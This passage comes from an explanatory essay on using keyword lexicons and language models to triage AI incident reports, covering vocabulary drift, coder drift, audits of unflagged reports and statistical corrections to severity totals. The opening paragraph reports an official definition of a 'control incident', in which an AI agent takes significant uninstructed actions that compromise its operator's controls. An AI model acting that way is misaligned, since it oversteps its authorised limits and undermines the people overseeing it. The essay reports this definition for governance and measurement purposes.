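The phrase has also entered the official vocabulary for incidents. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes federal guidance from October that defines a "super intelligence control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the controls its operator had set. An incident can qualify even if it affects nobody outside the company. The guidance uses "control near-miss" for events that came close. For triage, "control incident" would now be a more useful entry than "super intelligence",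 because it identifies a type of event.

An alarm list would wrongly move a report up the queue for using "Super Intelligence", while a sentiment lexicon such as VADER would wrongly move it down, since "super" is usually praise. In the earlier example, three uses of "intelligence" left a report of harm with a VADER total of +1 and a score of +0.25. If "super" had a weight of 2, writing "Super Intelligence" each time would raise the total to +7 and the score to 7/√64, or about +0.88, even though the harm would be the same.

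Agencies have adopted the term unevenly, so an office can't fix this by adjusting every score after 29 September. Giella found a State Department page that calls an initiative its flagship effort on "Super Intelligence" and then uses "AI" four times. California's governor ordered state agencies to keep "artificial intelligence", so state and federal reports on the same incident could get different scores.

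A better fix is to replace every version of the name with one neutral term before scoring. The program would need to recognise "superintelligence" whether it is written as one word or two, and to distinguish "SI" from the Spanish word *si* ("if"). The replacement would also erase a distinction that some texts make. Ted Lieu, a Democratic member of Congress, said Congress would use "SI" only for a frontier model at or near the level of superintelligence. In a document that follows Lieu's usage, "SI" should still count as a warning.

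### Harm words that cover milder harms

Meanings can also change without anyone ordering it. The psychologist Nick Haslam coined the term "concept creep" for the gradual widening of words for harm. *Concept Creep and Psychiatrization* lists his six original examples: abuse, addiction, bullying, mental disorder, prejudice and trauma. In the 1970s, researchers used "bullying" for repeated, intentional aggression by a stronger child against a weaker one. The word later spread horizontally, to new kinds of behaviour such as online harassment and shunning at work, and vertically, to milder behaviour such as a single or unintended act.

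Several of these words would be natural choices for a list of AI harms. If users increasingly write "addicted" or "traumatised" about minor experiences, a lexicon with fixed weights will give those complaints the scores that only serious cases used to get.

Researchers measure a word's vertical creep from the words around it. In *A Multidimensional Framework for Evaluating Lexical Semantic Change with Social Science Applications*, Baes, Haslam and Vylomova (2024) look up the five words on either side of each use in a table of 13,915 words that 1,827 Americans had rated from 1 to 9. One set of ratings covers how happy or unhappy a word made people feel, and another covers how calm or agitated. A related index of "semantic severity" combines the two. If "trauma" appears near "war" and "death" in one decade and near "exam" and "commute" in a later one, its severity score falls.

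Baes and colleagues also count how often one of 11 adjectives, such as "severe" or "devastating", comes directly before the term. If writers increasingly feel the need to add one of these adjectives, the term alone has probably become weaker.

The evidence for vertical creep is mixed. The severity of "trauma" fell in psychology abstracts after the 1970s. *Have the concepts of ‘anxiety’ and ‘depression’ been normalized or pathologized?* predicted a similar fall for "anxiety" and "depression" but found that both had become more severe. Pisl, Bucur and Podina (2025), in *Revisiting the Semantic Severity of Anxiety and Depression*, analysed the opening paragraphs of 4.7 million *New York Times* articles from 1970 to 2023. They found that "depression" became more severe, while "anxiety" and "trauma" showed no significant change.

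Pisl and colleagues also found a reason for the rise. "Depression" appeared increasingly in articles about mental health, where the words around it are grimmer than in articles about the economy. Within either group of articles, its severity had no relation to the year, so the word's meaning within each subject apparently had not changed. An incident office that saw a word's average severity change would need to check whether the mix of reports containing the word had changed.

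These indices are themselves lexicons with fixed weights. The ratings date from 2013, but researchers apply them to texts from the 1970s as if the force of the neighbouring words had not changed. The ratings also covered only about half of the words found near "mental health" and "mental illness" in general American English.

### When the news turns to other subjects

A lexicon's error rates could change if journalists wrote about different incidents, even if every word kept its meaning. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the monitor's reports into 14 themes, such as child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health. The share of coverage rose for some themes, rose and fell for others, and declined for the rest. A theme's share can fall even when its number of incidents increases. If health incidents rose from 50 out of 500 to 80 out of 1,600, their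 share would halve from 10% to 5%.

A lexicon's overall recall can change with the mix of incidents because it detects some harms more reliably than others. Suppose it catches 80% of severe physical injuries and 20% of severe privacy harms. If injuries make up 70% of severe cases and privacy harms the rest, overall recall is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62. If the share of injuries falls to 40%, overall recall drops to 0.44, even though recall for each type of harm is unchanged.

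A rising count of flagged reports could reflect only growth in the volume of AI news. In a conference talk, the OECD reported that the number of incidents was rising but that their share of all detected AI news events had remained stable.

The OECD also plans to add new kinds of sources, including submissions through an open reporting process, court rulings and decisions by supervisory authorities. Because judges and claimants write differently from journalists, the average lexicon score could shift in the month these texts arrive, and someone reading a chart might mistake this for a change in AI.

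### Writers who know the list

People also change their wording when they know or suspect that a program is searching for certain words. This is well documented for grant applications in the United States. Government Executive (2026) interviewed a program director at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research. Staff at the director's institute had to certify that grant documents did not contain words identified by a text-analysis tool. Nobody gave them the list, so the director and some colleagues compiled their own from terms that had caused trouble, including "gender" and "climate change". People may therefore soon work out which words are on a list even if it is kept secret.

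A study described by the BMJ Group compared the 2024 and 2025 abstracts of 1,967 NIH grants. Words related to diversity and other politically sensitive subjects disappeared at ten times the rate of other words. Because the comparison uses the same grants, a change in which projects won funding can't explain the result, though some researchers may have changed their work as well as their wording. The study's broader figures are harder to interpret because the rate of such words across all new grants halved between October and November 2024, before the new administration took office.

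Some writers substitute a milder phrase. Grist counted 889 National Science Foundation grants that mentioned "climate change" in 2023 and 148 in 2025, while mentions of "extreme weather" rose. The agency also approved fewer climate projects, which explains part of the fall. But Trent Ford, the Illinois state climatologist, told Grist that grants plainly about climate change got through without trouble if they left out the phrase.

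Writers also add words when it benefits them. A Department of Agriculture scientist told Grist about a project on growing plants without soil that had little to do with climate change but was given a climate label to satisfy the previous administration. The project lost its funding when the next administration eliminated projects with that label.

Companies have responded to a published lexicon in a similar way. Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2023) found in *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening* that firms whose filings attracted more machine readers reduced the negative language that algorithms penalise. They tested whether firms were responding to the algorithms by using two events, the publication of Loughran and McDonald's finance word list in 2011 and the release of the language model BERT in 2018. Replacing a word list with a language model therefore does not remove the incentive to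 avoid penalised language.

A company that files an AI incident report has a reason to avoid listed words, and could describe a false medical record as "inaccurate output", while a user who wants a quick reply has a reason to include them. Publishing the list makes an office's priorities easier to defend, but it also makes it easier for companies and users to word their reports this way.

### A rise in flags without a rise in harm

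Suppose 2% of reports are severe, and a lexicon has a recall of 0.60 and a false-alarm rate of 0.10. Out of 1,000 reports, it flags 12 of the 20 severe ones and 98 of the other 980, or 11.0% of the total. If people then start using harm words for milder cases and the false-alarm rate rises to 0.15, it flags 12 severe reports and 147 others, or 15.9%. The number of flags rises by about 45%, even though the amount of harm has not changed.

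The table compares this with two other changes.

| What changes | Severe reports | Recall | False-alarm rate | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2% | 0.60 | 0.10 | 11.0% |
| Harm words spread to milder cases | 2% | 0.60 | 0.15 | 15.9% |
| Companies avoid listed words | 2% | 0.30 | 0.10 | 10.4% |
| Severe incidents double | 4% | 0.60 | 0.10 | 12.0% |

If severe incidents actually double, the flagged share rises by only one percentage point, much less than it does from the widening of harm words. Halving the recall barely changes the total flagged, although the lexicon misses 14 of the 20 severe reports instead of 8. When severe reports are this rare, the flagged share mostly reflects false alarms.

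If an office knows the error rates, it can correct for them. The flagged share f is the sum of the severe reports caught and the false alarms:

f = p × recall + (1 − p) × false-alarm rate

where p is the share of reports that are truly severe. Solving for p gives

p = (f − false-alarm rate) / (recall − false-alarm rate)

Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. With the original figures, it gives the true share, p = (0.110 − 0.10) / (0.60 − 0.10) = 0.02. After the false-alarm rate rises to 0.15, the correct calculation is (0.159 − 0.15) / (0.60 − 0.15), which is again 0.02. But an office that still used the old rate of 0.10 would get (0.159 − 0.10) / (0.60 − 0.10) = 0.118 and conclude that 11.8% of reports were severe, almost six times the true share.

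Small errors in the false-alarm rate also distort the estimate. If the true rate were 0.10, using 0.09 would give an estimate of 3.9%, nearly double the truth, and using 0.11 would give zero. To measure the rate to within one percentage point with 95% confidence, the office would need about 3,500 non-severe reports that someone has read and rated, and it would have to repeat the work whenever it suspected drift.

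### Coders change their standards too

Those ratings come from people, whose standards can shift with what they see. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed volunteers 1,000 dots, one at a time, that ranged from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each was blue. After 200 dots, the researchers made blue dots rarer for some volunteers, who then began to accept as blue some purple dots that they would have rejected earlier. This happened even when the researchers warned volunteers that blue dots would become rarer, told them to be consistent, or paid them for consistency.

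The same happened with more complex judgements. When threatening faces became rare, people saw more neutral faces as threatening. When unethical research proposals became rare, people acting as ethics reviewers rejected more of the ambiguous ones. If severe incidents became a smaller share of an office's queue, its coders might similarly start to rate moderate harms as severe, and the published share of severe incidents might hardly fall.

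In another experiment, when blue dots became more common, people became stricter about what counted as blue. Coders who see many grave incidents may therefore come to treat cases they would once have called severe as routine.

Other studies have found the opposite effect. Airport screeners and radiologists tend to miss more targets when targets are rare. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025) tested whether feedback explains the difference. They asked medical professionals and novices to spot abnormal blood cells, and cut the share of abnormal cells from 50% to 20% partway through. When people learned after each answer whether it was right, both groups became more reluctant to call a cell abnormal, though the professionals less so. Without feedback, there was little or no shift.

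Lyu and colleagues conclude from earlier research that the widening Levari found is most reliable when people get no feedback, don't know how common the cases are, and have no clear standard to apply. Incident coders rarely get feedback, and severity has no definitive standard. But many coders will know that severe cases are rare, which by itself can make people stricter. So an office can't assume that its coders will drift in a particular direction.

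Coder drift can also hide lexicon drift. If people start using "trauma" for milder experiences and coders start rating those experiences as severe, many of the lexicon's new false alarms will count as correct. Its measured accuracy could stay the same even though the lexicon and the coders both now classify milder incidents as severe.

### When the model changes

When a language model rates each report in a separate request, the earlier reports aren't in its input, so they can't gradually shift its standard as they did the volunteers'. Putting 50 reports into one request could reintroduce the problem, because the model might then rate them relative to each other.

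Automatic raters that learn from the queue can err in the other direction, by missing cases of a category that has become rare. In *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, Albrecht and Spektor trained a very small neural network on a sequence in which one category became rare. On a test set where that category was still rare, the network missed 39% of the rare cases and almost none of the common ones. The network is far too simple to show how a large language model would behave. But Albrecht and Spektor point out that models trained to maximise accuracy generally favour the more common category, so an office that regularly retrains a classifier on recent reports should watch for missed cases in rare categories.

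For language models, the main danger is that an update changes how they rate reports. Suppose the old version rates 20 of a month's 1,000 reports as severe, and the new version rates 30 of the same reports that way. The published figure would jump by half on the day of the switch. Vocabulary usually drifts gradually, but an update has a specific date, so an office that records the model version knows where in its figures to look for a jump. It can also run both versions on the same reports for a few months and publish both results.

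The OECD monitor switched from its older classifier to language models in November 2024. Until the OECD finishes relabelling its earlier records, any change in severity across that date may partly reflect the new labelling method.

Keeping a fixed copy of a model avoids these jumps, but its training data goes out of date. A model trained before September 2026 would have no data on the "Super Intelligence" order. One sentence in its instructions could explain the new term, which is easier than revising a long word list. That sentence might also affect other ratings, so the office should treat it as an update and compare ratings from before and after the change.

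### Dated samples

An office can separate these causes if it keeps old reports. Each quarter, it saves a random sample of unedited reports, including those the lexicon did not flag, and trained coders rate them against a written definition. A year later, coders rate part of the old sample again, mixed with new reports and without the dates or earlier ratings. Removing the dates will not always hide a report's age, because coders can infer it when the report names a particular AI model.

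| Comparison | What stays the same | What a difference suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Last year's and today's ratings of the old reports | The reports | The coders' standard has changed |
| The lexicon's error rates on old and new reports, using today's ratings for both | The list and the coders | Words, subjects or writing habits have changed |
| Two model versions' ratings of the old reports | The reports and instructions | The model has changed |

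Suppose coders rate 20 of 1,000 reports as severe in 2026, then reread the same reports in 2027 and rate 30 as severe. If they also rate 30 of 1,000 new reports as severe, the apparent increase comes from a change in their standard. To tell whether the subjects of reports or their wording changed, the office can calculate error rates for each source and type of harm. If those rates are steady but the overall error rate has changed, the mix of reports has changed.

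The size of the sample determines which kinds of drift the office can detect. If 2% of reports are severe, a random sample of 500 will contain about ten severe reports and 490 others. With 490 non-severe reports, the office could estimate the false-alarm rate to within about three percentage points and would have a fair chance of noticing a rise from 10% to 15%. But if the lexicon caught six of the ten severe reports, its true recall could be anywhere from about 26% to 88%. Unless the office combined severe cases from several years, it would probably notice that harm words had spread to milder cases long before it noticed that companies had learned to avoid those words.

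## How should a lexicon be tested, and what job can it do?

Repeated samples can show that a lexicon has got worse, but only if someone measured how well it worked at the start. The order of the steps in that first test matters because a choice made too late can spoil the result. How strict the test needs to be depends on what happens to the reports the lexicon doesn't flag.

### Define severity, then collect and code reports

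An office should write down its definition of severity before anyone proposes words for the lexicon. The Reddit researchers whom Nguyen and colleagues discuss used a European court's statement on hate speech as their reference point and did not try to turn it into software. An incident office could use its governing law in the same way and add worked examples of borderline cases. The definition is meant to guide the people who rate the reports and is not an input to the program.

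The office next draws a sample that covers every source, language and type of harm it expects to handle. A simple random sample would include few reports from small sources, so the office can sample those sources more heavily if it records each report's chance of selection. Suppose it codes 250 of 500 user complaints and 950 of 9,500 other reports. Each coded complaint then represents two complaints, and each of the other coded reports represents ten.

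If 2% of reports are severe, a random sample of 1,000 will contain only about 20 severe ones. To measure recall to within 15 percentage points, the office needs about 40 severe cases for each type of harm it wants to check. It can add cases from court judgments or regulators' findings, but it should not find them by searching for words on the list, because the list is certain to catch those cases.

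Two people should then rate every sampled report without seeing the list's score, each other's ratings or any severity label that came with the report. Some researchers use a second rater for only part of the sample. In *A method to assess the trustworthiness of machine coding at scale*, Fussell, Stump and Holmes (2023) studied students' written answers about physics experiments. For one of their codes, two people rated a tenth of the answers, reached a kappa of 0.9, and left most of the rest to one person. That was reasonable with such high agreement, but the two experts in the MIT pilot reached only 0.31 on severity.

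A third, more experienced coder should settle disagreements and also check some of the reports on which the first two agreed. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) explains that two coders can agree and both be wrong, because hard items tend to mislead them in the same way. The paper suggests coding 10% to 20% of a collection and sending 10% to 25% of the coded items to the third coder. For 10,000 reports, that means coding 1,000 to 2,000 and rechecking 100 to 500. These ranges come from simulations in which about 43% of items were positive, so an office looking for a rare outcome may need more.

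### Why people are bad at choosing keywords

Once the office has coded reports, it can build its list, most obviously by asking knowledgeable staff for words. King, Lam and Roberts (2017), in *Computer-Assisted Keyword and Document Set Discovery from Unstructured Text*, tested how well people do this. They asked 43 people, mostly politics students at a selective college, for words that would pick out tweets about Obamacare, the American health insurance law, from 10,000 tweets containing "healthcare". The participants could look at a sample of the tweets.

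The median list had eight words. The participants listed 149 different words in total, and 66% of those each appeared on only one person's list. In a second test, about the 2013 Boston Marathon bombings, the median was seven words, and 59% of the different words each appeared on only one person's list. No two people produced the same list.

These differences changed the results. King and colleagues used each of the 43 bombing lists to select tweets and scored them with a sentiment lexicon. Public discussion in the month after the attack appeared extremely negative with some lists, but only slightly negative or even fairly positive with others, because those lists picked up messages of community spirit.

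People are much better at recognising a good keyword than at thinking of one, and most of the words were plainly relevant once somebody had suggested them. King and colleagues attribute the gaps to a well-studied memory effect, in which thinking of a few items on a list makes the others harder to recall.

Their remedy is to have a computer suggest words and a person choose among them. The user supplies a set of documents known to be about the subject and a larger set to search. The computer trains classifiers to tell the two sets apart, then finds the documents in the larger set that they mistakenly place in the first. It ranks the words that distinguish those documents from the rest. The user picks from the ranking and can repeat the process with the new words. An incident office could use its coded severe reports as the first set and its uncoded backlog as the second.

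In a test on the Boston tweets, the computer's top 145 words matched the recall of the 145 words from all 43 people combined and were generally much more precise. The computer worked without human help, but it listed "tsarnaev", the bombers' surname, among the words indicating that a tweet was *not* about the bombings, a mistake that anyone who had followed the news would have corrected.

The method can also find words people use to avoid detection. On Chinese social media, it found *bu xing le* ("not OK"), which users wrote because it has the same initials as Bo Xilai, a politician whose name the censors blocked. It might also find the bland phrases companies use for injuries, if the coders had recognised some of those reports as severe.

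Severity is harder to find with keywords than the bombings, which were a single event with its own vocabulary. About 30% of the tweets in the search set were relevant. When King and colleagues reduced that share to 1%, precision fell sharply after the first few keywords. An office where 2% of reports are severe should therefore expect a few good keywords followed by many poor ones.

Another way to build a list is to expand a set of seed words. Fast, Chen and Bernstein (2016), in *Empath*, trained a neural network on 1.8 billion words of amateur fiction. Given seeds such as "bleed" and "punch", the network proposes other words for violence, and online workers remove the bad suggestions. The main check was that Empath's word counts correlated at 0.906 with LIWC's for similar categories. This is good evidence that the two programs count similar words, but it does not show that either measures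 severity. The office has to test any list against its own coded reports.

### Keep the test reports out of sight

The office should divide its coded reports into a training set and a test set before anyone builds the list. Fussell and colleagues warn that test results can be too good even if no test report is in the training set, because the test reports may still influence which words the researchers choose. All reports of the same incident should go into the same set. Otherwise a victim's name could enter the list from one article and then flag another article about the same incident.

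For this stage, *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) requires that the list and the plan for testing it be final before anyone looks at the test ratings. If the list fails, staff may read the reports it missed and add words, but those reports then count as development data, and the revised list must be tested on new reports.

It also helps to hold back one whole source for testing, such as a news site or a company's filings. As Fussell and colleagues note, a good kappa on familiar texts doesn't guarantee a good kappa on texts from a new source. A good kappa also doesn't show whether a program counts too many cases or too few.

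### Ten thousand reports

Suppose an office receives 10,000 reports, of which 200 are severe, and its keyword list has a recall of 0.60 and a false-alarm rate of 0.10.

| | Severe | Not severe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 120 | 980 | 1,100 |
| Not flagged | 80 | 8,820 | 8,900 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Precision is 120 out of 1,100, or 10.9%, so staff would read about nine reports for each severe one.

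The recall of 60% applies only if staff read all 1,100 flagged reports. If they have time for only 400 and choose them at random from the flagged pile, they will find about 44 severe cases, a recall of 22%. They may find more by reading the highest-scoring reports first. The figure to publish is therefore recall at the number of reports staff can read, overall and for each type of harm.

That figure needs to be compared with three alternatives. Reading 1,100 reports at random would find 22 severe cases on average, so the list finds more than five times as many as chance would. But if reading the 1,100 longest reports found 110 severe cases, most of the benefit would be available without a list. The third alternative is a language-model rater that applies the same written definition to the same reports.

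The office should also count how many severe cases both methods find. Suppose the language model finds 170 of the 200 severe cases and the list finds 120. If all 120 are among the 170, the list adds no severe cases. If 15 of them are cases the model missed, the list could be a useful supplement even though it is the weaker method.

### Reading what the list did not flag

In a live queue, nobody knows that 80 of the 8,900 unflagged reports are severe, and Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that reading the flagged reports can't reveal it. Two queues could have identical flagged reports even if every unflagged report is trivial in one and severe in the other. Someone who reads only the flagged reports can't tell the two queues apart, so no calculation based on those reports can put an upper limit on the number of severe reports the list missed. The lawyers who thought they had found 75% of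 their documents were in this position.

The office therefore has to read a random sample of unflagged reports. Suppose it reads 300 and finds no severe ones. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) gives surgeons a rule that applies here. If something has not happened in n cases, its true rate could still be as high as 3/n, at the 95% confidence level. For 300 reports that is 1%, or as many as 89 missed cases in 8,900.

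A clean sample of 300 would therefore not rule out a list that misses 80 cases, which is what this list does. The office would get such a sample about 6% of the time. Larger clean samples are more informative:

| Unflagged reports read, with none severe | Missed cases still possible | Lowest recall still possible |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 89 | 57% |
| 1,000 | 27 | 82% |
| 3,000 | 9 | 93% |

The rule is slightly too cautious for the last row, where the sample is a third of the pile. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari also prove that better sampling can't avoid most of this reading. To rule out m misses among N unflagged reports, any valid audit has to read a number of them roughly proportional to N/m. This is true even if the auditors read every flagged report and use what they have read so far to choose each new one.

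A lexicon can also miss a large share of severe reports even when few of the reports it leaves unflagged are severe. Only 0.9% of the unflagged reports are severe, so the office could truthfully say that 99% of what it set aside was not severe. But because severe reports are rare throughout the queue, that 0.9% amounts to 40% of all severe cases.

Coder error raises the limit further. If coders recognise only 80% of severe reports, finding none in a sample of 300 is compatible with up to 111 missed cases instead of 89.

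Lawyers who search large collections of documents face the same difficulties. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) criticises the claim that a sample of 385 or 2,400 documents measures recall precisely. Samples of those sizes estimate a percentage of all documents to within 5 and 2 percentage points, but recall depends only on the relevant documents. In the incident queue, a random sample of 2,400 reports would include about 48 severe ones, and the margin on a recall of 60% would be about 14 points, so the sample might reveal a major failure but couldn't guarantee that the lexicon works.

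*Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021) describes a practice called "accept on zero". Reviewers sample the unread documents, and if they find a relevant one, they use the sample to improve the search and try again until a sample contains none. Repeating the test makes passing by luck more likely. If an office revised its list ten times without improving it, and drew 300 new reports each time, it would have a 48% chance of passing at least once (1 − 0.936¹⁰).

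### Four jobs for a list

The most demanding job is **sole gatekeeper**, in which nobody reads a report unless the list flags it. In the example, 80 severe cases would go unread, and staff would no longer see the reports where they could find new words for the list. To justify this use, an office would need high recall for every source and type of harm, a large audit of unflagged reports, and repeat tests as vocabulary changes. Such an audit would take up much of the reading time the list was meant to save.

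A list can be longer and less precise if it serves as a broad first filter, because a language model or a person then examines what it passes on. Suppose the office adds words until recall reaches 0.95 and the false-alarm rate 0.40. The list then passes on 4,110 reports, including 190 of the severe ones. If a language model identifies 90% of those 190, the office finds 171 severe cases, compared with 180 if the model had examined every report.

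The filter cut the model's work by 59% but missed nine severe cases. For 10,000 short reports, running the model on everything would probably be better. The filter makes more sense for millions of articles, a scale at which the OECD monitor already relies on concept tags, or for confidential reports that an office can't send to an outside model. Its discards still need to be audited, because the later stage can't correct mistakes in reports it never receives.

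For the third job, the list contains a few terms that **always send a report to a person**, such as "died", "suicide" or "wrongful death". Reports without these terms go through the normal process, as they would without the list. The office has much less to prove because it doesn't use the list to judge those reports. It doesn't need to limit how many severe reports the list misses, and it can get most of the evidence it needs by reading the flagged reports. If a term appears in 40 reports and ten are severe, staff read four reports for each severe one, which is close to the yield of the device-death search. They can drop a term if only one in 200 reports containing it is severe.

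Adding such a rule to another method can only increase the number of severe reports selected, but if reading time is fixed, each false alarm takes the place of another report. The office should therefore set aside limited time for the reports the rule selects. It should also avoid presenting the rule as a severity score, or staff may treat the remaining reports as minor.

The fourth job is to **audit existing severity labels**, such as a company's labelling of its own report as "minor" or a language model's rating of an article as describing no physical harm. Nguyen and colleagues warn that existing labels may not mean what they appear to mean. On social media, for instance, a downvote can mean that a post is offensive or merely that the voter disagrees with it. A keyword search can find contradictions, such as "died" in a report labelled "minor", and a person can then decide which is right.

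A narrow list suits this job better than a broad one. Suppose 50 of the 200 severe reports are labelled "minor", as are all 9,800 non-severe reports. If the original list worked as well on the mislabelled reports as on other severe ones, staff would read 1,010 reports to find 30 of the 50. With a shorter list that had a recall of 0.30 and a false-alarm rate of 0.01, they would read 113 reports to find 15. The shorter list's recall could be lower in practice if companies choose bland wording as well as mild labels. Because the audit misses some mislabelled reports, it can find wrong labels but can't certify that the rest are right.

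### Correcting the totals

An office may also want to publish how many severe incidents it received. Counting the flagged reports would give 1,100 instead of 200. The epidemiologists' formula corrects such a count if the office knows the list's current error rates. A human-coded random sample can correct it directly, and several methods use the same basic procedure. *More power to you* (Mozer and Miratrix, 2023) describes this procedure for trials in education. Researchers code a random sample by hand, train a program to predict the human scores, use the program to score every document, and adjust the result by the differences between human and machine scores in the sample.

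Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) developed a general version in *Prediction-Powered Inference* that requires no assumptions about how the machine makes its predictions. In the simplest case, suppose the list flags 1,100 of the 10,000 reports and the office codes a random 1,000. On average, the list will have flagged 110 of those, while the coders find 20 severe. The list's count is 90 too high in a tenth of the queue, so it is probably about 900 too high overall. Subtracting 900 from 1,100 gives an estimate of 200 severe reports.

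Design-based supervised learning, which Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, introduced, gives every report a corrected value:

corrected value = g + (R/π) × (y − g)

Here g is a prediction of the human rating, based on the list's result and any other known facts about the report. R is 1 if a person coded the report and 0 if not, π is the report's chance of being coded, and y is the human rating (1 for severe, 0 for not severe). In the example, g would be about 0.109 for a flagged report and 0.009 for an unflagged one. The corrected values add up to the right total on average even if g is badly wrong, because the second term cancels its errors. This holds only if π is known, so the office must record how it chose its sample.

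Both methods are right on average, but they differ in precision. By hand-coding alone, the office would estimate 200 severe reports, give or take about 82. Design-based supervised learning would reduce that margin to about 80, so this lexicon adds almost nothing to the human sample. Simple subtraction would increase the margin to about 184, because the lexicon's many false alarms add noise. If a rater with 90% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate replaced the lexicon, design-based supervised learning would reduce the margin to about 54.

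These corrections matter even when automatic labels seem accurate. In a simulation by Egami and colleagues with labels that were 90% accurate, the uncorrected 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 40% of the time. On a real data set about misinformation, a language model was 78% accurate, and its uncorrected estimate of the share of misinformation was off by nine percentage points. With 100 expert labels, the correction removed nearly all of that bias.

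Errors do the most damage when they differ between the groups being compared. In *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression*, TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan (2023) examined Perspective, a program that rates the toxicity of online comments. It was 92% accurate on 448,000 comments, but it was more likely to mislabel a comment as toxic if the writer mentioned their race or ethnicity. Using Perspective's labels, the researchers found a small negative link between toxicity and the number of likes, but using human labels, they detected none. An incident office could make a similar mistake when comparing industries if its keyword list raised more false alarms in one than in another.

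TeBlunthuis and colleagues correct for this with a statistical model of how the program's errors depend on the true category and on other facts about the text. They stress that publishing precision, recall or F1 doesn't remove the bias. Of 48 studies they reviewed, 85% reported such figures and only one corrected for the bias. The review covered trained classifiers, but they extend the argument to dictionaries.

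Corrections need enough human labels. *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues, 2025) compared two correction methods, prediction-powered inference and design-based supervised learning, on four data sets. On average, both improved on expert labels alone, but they became unstable with fewer than 200 expert labels. Design-based supervised learning usually did better than prediction-powered inference, but on one data set it did worse than expert labels alone. The researchers were estimating relationships between variables, which is harder than estimating the share of severe reports.

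The human labels also have to be right. In simulations by Chew and Williams, the standard correction treated the majority label from two fallible coders as the truth. Its 95% intervals for the share of positive items contained the true share only 43% to 82% of the time. Adding a second correction based on a third person's rulings on some of the items brought this back to about 95%, but that still assumes the third person applies the definition correctly. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) explores a way to combine several imperfect measurements when no reliable labels exist.

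None of these methods identifies the reports the office has missed. Egami and colleagues say that classifying individual documents is outside the scope of their method. In the example, an unflagged report that nobody has coded gets a corrected value of 0.009, whether it describes a death or a typing error. An unflagged report that a coder has found to be severe gets 0.009 + 10 × 0.991, or about 9.9, because it stands for ten reports in the total. The random sample of 1,000 would uncover about eight of the 80 missed cases, so the office could publish a sound estimate of 200 severe incidents while about 72 of them remained unread.
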